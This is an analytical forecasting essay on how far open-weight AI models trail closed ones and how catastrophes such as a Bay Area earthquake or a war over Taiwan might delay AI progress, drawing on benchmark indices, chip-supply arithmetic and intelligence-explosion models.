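Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the latest figures on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It uses an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days since its release. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so the best Chinese model was at most about three months behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

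The lag on any given day depends on who released a model last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. On a separate Artificial Analysis index, the model cut the gap with the best closed model from 12 points to 3 in October, but by early December it was 11 to 12 points behind again (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026)).

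Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days. It combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open-weight models lagged by four months on average.

Epoch AI's test for "not significantly better" sets a low bar for open models. Epoch AI recalculates the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. Requiring the open model to have the higher best estimate raises the lag to six months. Open models also don't seem to be closing the gap, since Epoch AI previously found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025.

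Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Before Kimi K3 came out in July, common estimates put China six to 12 months behind (Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)).

Government tests and studies of particular skills give similar or somewhat longer lags for open-weight models. CAISI has tested DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated the lag in cybersecurity, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and so has Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

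| Estimate | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | best open-weight model, also Chinese | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | best Chinese models | 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 (Semafor) | open-weight models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
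| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, and followers seem to do this more than leaders. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

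CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4%, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPQA Diamond is also too easy to separate these models, since even the best can gain only a few more points.

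The choice of benchmark also matters over longer periods. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Open and closed models eventually both score near the maximum on an old test, so the gap between them seems to vanish.

Kimi K3 shows how much the tests matter. In the results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, scaling01 reports. A week after the model's announcement, the British and American testing centers published a less favorable assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run code of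 their own choosing in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The leading labs also have models they haven't released. If they typically keep a model to themselves for two months, the true lag is two months longer than comparisons of public models show. Even an accurate lag in months doesn't measure the size of the gap in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, notes that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June, but it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best closed model scored 60.

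Six months is a reasonable working figure for the lag, given the stricter version of Epoch AI's test and CAISI's estimates.

### From a lag to a delay

If the leading labs vanished, labs six months behind them should reach the old frontier in six months, provided they can keep up their speed alone. The short lag does not show that they can. A cyclist riding close behind another saves a lot of energy, so the small distance between them does not show how fast the second would ride without the first.

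Suppose the followers start *L* months behind and then progress at *p* times the pace of the old frontier. They need *L*/*p* months to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. Meanwhile, the frontier would have kept moving if the catastrophe had not happened. After *t* months, the delay compared with that world is

*d* = *L* + (1 − *p*)*t*

If the lag is six months and the pace of progress doesn't change, regaining the old frontier takes six months and the delay stays at six months permanently. If the pace halves, regaining the old frontier takes a year. By then the delay is also a year, and it keeps growing by half a month every month.

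| Lag at the start | Pace afterward | Old frontier returns after | Delay after 1 year | Delay after 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | unchanged | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | halved | 6 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 6 months | unchanged | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | halved | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | unchanged | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
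| 8 months | halved | 16 months | 14 months | 26 months |

After three years, the pace of progress matters far more than the lag. Nobody has measured what that pace would be, but the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress roughly indicates what would halve it. If the whole field worked like one lab, losing half its research labor and half its research compute would halve its pace. Losing only half the labor would slow it much less.

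The followers would probably not slow down right away. Until they reached the old frontier, they would know that what they were attempting was possible, and they might still be able to study the leaders' last models. If they kept their full pace for the first six months and then dropped to half, the delay would be nine months after one year and 21 months after three.

### How much the followers copy

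Trailing labs learn from leading ones by reading their papers, hiring their staff and reconstructing their methods. They also use distillation, in which a lab asks a leading lab's model millions of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers.

Distillation can transfer a lot of skill cheaply. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distill R1 in this way, and that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic found more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude, according to a summary of the company's February post in *The AI Loophole*.

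People disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on distilling US models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own inventions, including a new optimizer and a new attention mechanism. The agencies and Moonshot each have an obvious interest in their own account.

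A small test came in the autumn of 2026, when American labs tightened their defenses against distillation. Chinese labs then released no major flagship model for more than two months. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 takes as evidence against the claim that Chinese labs only distill. The release is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, which is where distilled data helps most, and it could have collected that data before the defenses tightened. But two months without a flagship is too short to show that the defenses worked.

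Kimi K3's poor results on hacking tests may be another clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers would have seen few good examples.

Followers clearly do some research of their own. DeepSeek invented MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Other labs, including American ones, can use both. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy other labs.

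The biggest advances have come from the leading labs. Google and OpenAI developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute. If that is right, such advances would still be possible without OpenAI and Anthropic, as long as someone else took over their data centers.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times as far. Losing it would cause a different kind of delay from losing the leaders' ideas. Suppose distillation triples a lab's efficiency and then becomes impossible. The lab has to find a threefold gain by other means, but only once. At the rate of software progress that Epoch AI estimates, about sixfold a year, this would take

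ln(3) / ln(6) ≈ 0.61 years

or about seven months, and longer if the lab's own research is slower than the field's. By contrast, a lab that relied on the leaders for new ideas would progress more slowly every year until somebody else supplied them.

A halved pace is therefore a plausible guess for Chinese labs that kept working with their current chips. It is probably too pessimistic for the whole field, because Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft would have more compute than before and could hire any surviving researchers.

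### The same chips

Labs in London, Seattle, Paris and Beijing can replace one another if a city is lost, but nearly all of them depend on TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips as well as Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Chinese labs are under US export controls, and DW reports that they have concentrated on models built with "good enough" technology. They still use many Nvidia chips, which they buy, rent abroad or smuggle in.

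More labs therefore give little protection against the loss of Taiwan. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three labs has a 2% chance of being destroyed by a local disaster in a given year, and that Taiwan's chip production has a 1% chance of stopping. If the local disasters are independent, the chance of losing all three labs to them is 0.02³, or 0.0008%. The chance that all three lose their supply of new chips is still 1%. A fourth lab in another country, with the same 2% risk, would make losing every lab to local disasters fifty times less likely, but it wouldn't reduce the risk to the chip supply.

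If Taiwan's factories stopped, every lab's compute would grow more slowly at the same time, so no lab could make up for the others. Chinese labs would be a partial exception, because China has its own fabs.

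## How long a regional catastrophe would delay AI

The possible loss of Taiwan's factories should change expectations about AI more if a war there is likely and if AI could not progress far without new chips.

### A 30% chance that war derails AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are among the few forecasters who have put a number on the risk. They estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, assuming that the world is otherwise on course for transformative AGI. If such a war comes, they think it has a 75% chance of pushing transformative AGI past 2042. The chance that war does not derail it is therefore

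1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70

Most of the risk comes from Taiwan. Based on other people's forecasts, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lean toward about a 30% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and about a 10% chance of a global war. They settle on 40% because they expect rivals to become more willing to fight as one country gets close to AGI. They separately estimate a 10% chance of nuclear war between great powers and a 70% chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay. If that were the only risk of war, the chance of avoiding derailment would be 93%.

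TSMC has competitors, which could shorten the delay. When the essay came out in 2023, Samsung was perhaps one generation of technology behind TSMC, and it had made Nvidia's gaming processors as recently as 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect production to move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants after an invasion, but they think this would take years, partly because those fabs would have no free capacity.

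They are probably right about that, but a delay of a few years doesn't justify a figure of 75%. Since they expect transformative AGI to arrive late in the period if at all, a five-year delay would push it past the deadline in somewhat more than half of cases. A figure of 75% requires a delay longer than five years or arrival dates even closer to the deadline. If AI companies could get most of their chips back within two to five years, 50% would be a better guess, and the chance of avoiding derailment by war would rise from 70% to 80%.

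The essay's long timeline matters even more. A steady risk that adds up to 40% by the end of 2042 is about 2.6% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that shorter timelines lower the odds of derailment, and this yearly rate shows by how much:

| Years until transformative AGI | Chance of severe war first | Chance of derailment, at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 12% | 9% |
| 10 | 23% | 17% |
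| 19.5 (the essay's assumption) | 40% | 30% |

The figures for short periods may be too low, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk of war to rise as AGI approaches.

Critics also object to multiplying ten probabilities, which makes almost anything look unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that such a method is "almost fated to produce low odds". They mention a well-known failure in 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to survive the sixth.

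This objection may invalidate the essay's overall estimate of 0.4%, but it has little bearing on the part about war. Removing the risk of war would raise the estimate only to about 0.6%. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply the same method to the year 2100, they get 41%, with a 90% chance of avoiding derailment by war. They reason that the world would have had time by then to recover from a delay of decades.

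### The odds of a war over Taiwan

Most AI forecasts leave such a war out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes this omission, using the AI Futures Project as an example. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and the group's later forecasts do not mention a conflict over Taiwan. In another scenario that the post cites, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only because the United States launched cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

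The post argues that China might well attack for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes superintelligence seriously. According to the post, forecasters can reasonably build a model without outside shocks, but they should say so and estimate the odds of those shocks separately. This seems fair, especially for forecasts that reach into the 2030s, as those of some *AI 2027* forecasters now do, though a forecast for next year can safely ignore such shocks.

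Estimates of the risk differ about threefold.

| Forecast | Made in | Chance | Average risk per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six superforecasters: conflict with 100 or more deaths within five years | July 2021 | 14% | 3% |
| Metaculus: invasion by 2030 | May 2023 | 29% | 5% |
| Metaculus: invasion by 2035 | May 2023 | 40% | 4% |
| Manifold: invasion before 2030 | 2025 or 2026 | 37% | 10% in 2028 and 2029 |

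Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts, and Manifold is a prediction market that mostly uses play money. Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, which the post's author thought was a bit high and bet against.

The five-year period covered by the superforecasters' estimate ended in July 2026 without such a conflict. This is weak evidence about which estimate is best, because even if the risk were 10% a year, there would be a 59% chance of no such conflict in five years.

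More recent reports suggest that the risk is low for now and will rise later. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that American officials think China's armed forces are behind schedule, partly because of anti-corruption campaigns, and that Beijing is waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again, China may consider force. The opinion piece *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that talk of 2027 has caused needless panic and that many observers overstate the likelihood of war.

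A reasonable guess is therefore about 1% for 2027 and 3% to 5% a year after that, or roughly 12% by the end of 2030. This covers only invasion. Metaculus gave a 35% chance of a blockade by 2030 and a 29% chance of an invasion, and many of the wars in these forecasts would presumably include both.

If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, it will probably come before the most dangerous years for Taiwan. If it takes until 2040, there is perhaps a two in five chance that a war over Taiwan comes first.

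### Whether progress needs new chips

Losing 90% of new AI chips for a year would set the world's compute back by about ten months. Whether AI itself would fall ten months behind depends on how much of its progress comes from chips.

Whitfill and colleagues give the strongest reasons to expect the full delay. They write the time horizon of AI models, *Y*, as a function of training compute *C* and the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

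*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Efficiency improves at a rate that depends on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

A positive *β* means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. In the long run, algorithms then improve at *λ*/*β* times the rate at which experimental compute grows, so slower growth in compute slows both training and the search for better methods. If compute grew by 20% a year instead of tripling, the time horizon would grow at a sixth of its usual rate.

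Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, though the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated the delay if OpenAI's compute followed its own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. These delays are large, even though they come from an ordinary slowdown in spending and not a war. The team also published a web tool that converts any path of future compute into a forecast, so other forecasters could easily add the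 loss of Taiwan to theirs.

Anthropic's figures from December 2026 suggest the opposite. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that set new records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply to that post points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

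10²⁶ operations is not much by today's standards. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. At this rate, Colossus 2, which has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s, could do 10²⁶ operations in two days. If the chip factories were lost, labs could therefore still train models as large as most of this year's Claude models, or many times larger.

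Better methods explain how Anthropic got so much out of so little compute. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. The later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning, made the difference. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

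But the researchers who found these methods needed chips for their experiments. The 10²⁶ operations counted for a final training run do not include the compute used in the failed attempts before it. Anthropic's figures are therefore compatible with a weaker version of Whitfill and colleagues' argument, in which compute matters mainly because researchers need it for experiments.

We can estimate the delay on this middle view. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, and larger training runs and more data for most of the rest. If the number of researchers stays the same and software progress depends on research compute as in the formula Tadepalli uses, software would improve at about 82% of its usual speed in a year with 90% fewer new chips, because the existing chips would still be available. Training compute would grow at 17%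 of its usual rate that year.

| Time with 90% fewer new chips | Delay to compute | Delay to AI on the middle view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 10 months | 4 to 5 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 10 to 13 months |

The delay more than doubles in the second year because researchers fall further behind on the experiments they would otherwise have run. The delay would be longer if AI systems did much of the research, because those systems also need chips.

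Frontier labs could also take a larger share of the existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Doubling their share would give them as much additional compute as almost eight months of normal growth. Other users would have to give up chips they now use to rank posts or choose advertisements, and a shortage would make those chips very expensive.

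A government could force such a transfer. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates an invasion within the *AI 2027* scenario. It assumes that the flow of new chips to American companies falls by a factor of 12 to 18, and that the US government responds by giving the leading lab its rivals' computers. This would multiply that lab's compute by 2.5, which equals ten months of normal growth, so it would offset the first year's losses, but only for that lab.

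In the simulation, whether the American lead survives depends on how strongly compute affects progress. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, the leading American company stays ahead unless China steals its model. If progress is proportional to compute itself, the leading Chinese company catches up by late 2028. The post is an amateur effort, and the invasion dates it assumes, in March and November 2026, have passed. But it shows that uncertainty about algorithms can matter as much as anything that happens in the war.

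### An intelligence explosion on existing chips

New chips would matter least in a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself on existing chips. Eth and Davidson consider this possible. Whether the process speeds up or dies out depends on how fast improvements become harder to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this with a number called *r*:

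*r* = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If *r* is 2, doubling the research inputs doubles efficiency twice. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do, which leads to *r* more doublings. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last, causing an intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, the rounds shrink and progress slows. In Davidson's example with *r* above 1, software improves explosively within five to eight months after AI takes over the research.

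Skeptics reply that research also needs experiments, and that more AI researchers can't run more experiments on a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Because labor has an exponent of 0.55, doubling the labor while research compute stays fixed raises the total input by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. For the process to speed up, *r* then has to exceed

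1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8

If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and research inputs triple, *r* would be about 1.6. That is enough for an explosion if experiments are no obstacle, but not if they are. Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, so the threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8. The tripling of research inputs is only an assumption, and a slightly different figure could put *r* above or below any threshold in this range.

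Another reason for doubt, discussed in Davidson's 2026 article, is that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. His made-up example is a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each word. It makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a much larger one four times as efficient. In the past, labs discovered such methods and then scaled up their training runs, so the methods looked better every year. During an explosion on fixed hardware, this extra gain would disappear, so estimates of *r* from past data are too high.

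He thinks the error is probably small, because companies likely compare each new model with a fairly recent one. In another example with invented numbers, correcting the error reduces a year's efficiency gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would show how large the error is.

The same correction applies after the loss of Taiwan, whether or not an explosion follows. If training runs stop growing, algorithms that work best at large scale will bring smaller gains than they used to. The estimated delay of four to five months for the first year is therefore somewhat too short.

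The effect of losing the factories depends mainly on how close an explosion is. If one were six months away at the normal pace of progress, losing 90% of new chips today would delay it by about three months on the middle view. If it were two years away, the delay would be a year or more, because the shortage would have time to slow research badly. Once an explosion had begun, chips due in the following year would arrive too late to matter much. Similarly, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an invasion to cause a long delay only if it comes before the world has built enough hardware for transformative AGI.

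However, the companies might not let an intelligence explosion run at full speed. Kaplan writes that AI developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, given how uncertain alignment is. If people check each step, the process could take years instead of months, and new chips would matter again.

If an intelligence explosion were imminent, AI progress would depend more on the Bay Area and less on Taiwan. The labs would need a few large data centers and their current researchers, at least to supervise the work. A disaster that stopped a lab for six weeks would delay the explosion at that lab by about six weeks, and a competitor might reach it first.

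### Six catastrophes compared

The delays in this table are rough estimates for the whole field of AI, measured against a world without the catastrophe. They combine the calculations for researchers, data centers and chips with a good deal of judgment, and they leave out the effects of any general recession.

| Catastrophe | What is lost | What replaces it | Estimated delay | Assumption that matters most |
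| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bay Area earthquake of magnitude 7 or more | weeks of work, many homes and offices, probably few researchers | remote work, offices in other cities | 2 weeks to 3 months | how soon researchers have power, internet and housing |
| Mass-casualty attack in the Bay Area | up to thousands of researchers and their know-how | survivors, labs elsewhere, AI systems | 3 months to 2 years | the pace of progress without the leading labs |
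| Loss of one computing region | up to a fifth of the world's AI compute | new chips, rented machines | less than 3 months | how fast companies can power replacement chips |
| Earthquake beneath a Taiwanese science park | 3 to 12 months of that park's output | TSMC's other fabs, chips already delivered | 1 to 8 months | how many EUV machines survive |
| War over Taiwan | most new AI chips for a year or more | Arizona, Samsung, Intel, existing chips | 6 months to 4 years | how much progress depends on new chips |
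| US–China war that hits several places | Taiwan's chips, some data centers, trade, perhaps Korean memory | surviving plants and labs, government money | 2 to 10 years | how far the war spreads and how long it lasts |

The lower figure for a mass-casualty attack is the delay if much of one leading lab is lost but its competitors survive. The upper figure is the delay if all the Bay Area labs are destroyed and the trailing labs then progress at half the old pace for three years.

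The upper figure for an earthquake in Taiwan assumes that the fabs in Tainan make 80% of the world's AI processors and stay closed for a year. Compute would then fall about eight months behind. If the fabs reopened after three months, better software and chips already in transit would hide most of the loss.

The delay from a war over Taiwan could vary widely because both the length of the chip shortage and its effect on AI are uncertain. If factories elsewhere produced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of prewar output in the first five years, and compute would otherwise have kept tripling, compute would be more than three years behind by the end of the fifth year. AI would fall that far behind only if its progress depends on new chips as heavily as Whitfill and colleagues assume. The delay could be shorter than six months if an intelligence explosion on existing chips were only months away.

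The estimate for a wider war is the least reliable of the six. Nobody knows which targets either side would attack, and a large nuclear exchange would no longer be a regional catastrophe. But even a ten-year delay would be short compared with the centuries Chalmers allows in his argument.

When each delay is multiplied by its yearly probability, a war over Taiwan matters roughly twenty times as much as a major Bay Area earthquake. An earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the Bay Area has about a 2.4% chance each year. If it delayed AI by six weeks, the expected delay would be about one day per year. For a war with a 4% yearly chance and an 18-month delay, it would be about three weeks per year.

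### When the replacements fail too

The delay in each scenario depends on replacements, but a common-cause failure could disable the replacements along with the original. A Bay Area earthquake would be a small-scale example. OpenAI and Anthropic could each continue the field's work if the other stopped, but an earthquake could close both companies' offices at once.

Treating such losses as independent can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose that in any year, there is a 3% chance that a war stops Taiwan's chip production, and a 1% chance that a war stops South Korea's memory production. If the two were unrelated, the chance of losing both in one year would be

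0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003

or one in about 3,300. But American forces have bases in South Korea, and North Korea might use a war over Taiwan as an opportunity. If one Taiwan war in four stopped the Korean plants, the chance of losing both would be at least 0.75% a year, or 25 times as high.

Losing Korean memory as well as Taiwanese processors would do little additional harm at first, because the world would already be unable to make many accelerators. It would do more harm later, when TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Samsung's in Texas could replace some of the lost processors, but few of those could go into finished accelerators without South Korean memory. A shortage that might have eased within two years could instead last until new memory plants are built.

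Unlike an earthquake, an enemy can also attack the replacements. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might disable American fabs with cyberattacks, and that the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. There may then be nobody making advanced chips, and the country with the most existing chips would have the advantage. The United States currently has the most, so China would have a reason to attack American data centers too.

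In a war, the military would also compete for the resources that survived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention that armies could draft AI researchers and governments could take over chips for military use. For example, an undamaged data center in Tennessee might be used to analyze satellite images until the war ended.

### Recession and lost investment

If a catastrophe leaves the chip factories intact, frightened investors could delay AI more than the physical damage does. Suppose a large earthquake in the Bay Area leads investors to cut spending on AI chips by a quarter for a year. If compute would otherwise have tripled that year, it would grow only 2.5-fold. That is a delay of two months, compared with the six weeks a typical Bay Area lab might lose from the earthquake itself.

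| Cut in spending on new AI chips for one year | Delay to compute |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | about 3 weeks |
| 25% | 2 months |
| 50% | 4.4 months |

An earthquake alone probably would not cut investment by a quarter, because it would not reduce demand for AI, and most of the data centers that investors pay for are in other states. But it might set off a fall in share prices that was already likely. Losing several leading labs in an attack would give investors a stronger reason to pull out, especially if they feared another attack.

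During a war over Taiwan, a drop in AI funding would matter little at first, because only a tenth of the usual chips would be for sale and companies could cut their spending a great deal and still buy them all. Funding would matter more for rebuilding. New fabs cost tens of billions of dollars each, and a war that reduced world output by almost a tenth would make it hard to raise that much privately. The threat of war could also discourage investment, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, so some delay might begin before any fighting.

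They estimate the risk of an economic depression separately, at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years. They think half of such depressions would delay transformative AGI past their deadline, which gives a 5% chance of derailment. The evidence from the 1930s is mixed. US patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s, yet inventors produced many important technologies during the Depression.

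Multiplying the separate estimates for war and depression probably understates the chance of both happening, because a war over Taiwan is one of the most likely causes of a depression. This overlap makes the total chance of derailment slightly lower than the separate estimates imply, but it makes the worst cases worse, since the world would have to replace its chip factories while short of money.

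Governments could replace part of the lost private investment. The United States paid for the atomic bomb during World War II, and a government that believed AI would decide the next war might spend more on it than investors ever had. The money would speed up construction of fabs and data centers, but governments still couldn't buy chips that no factory could make.
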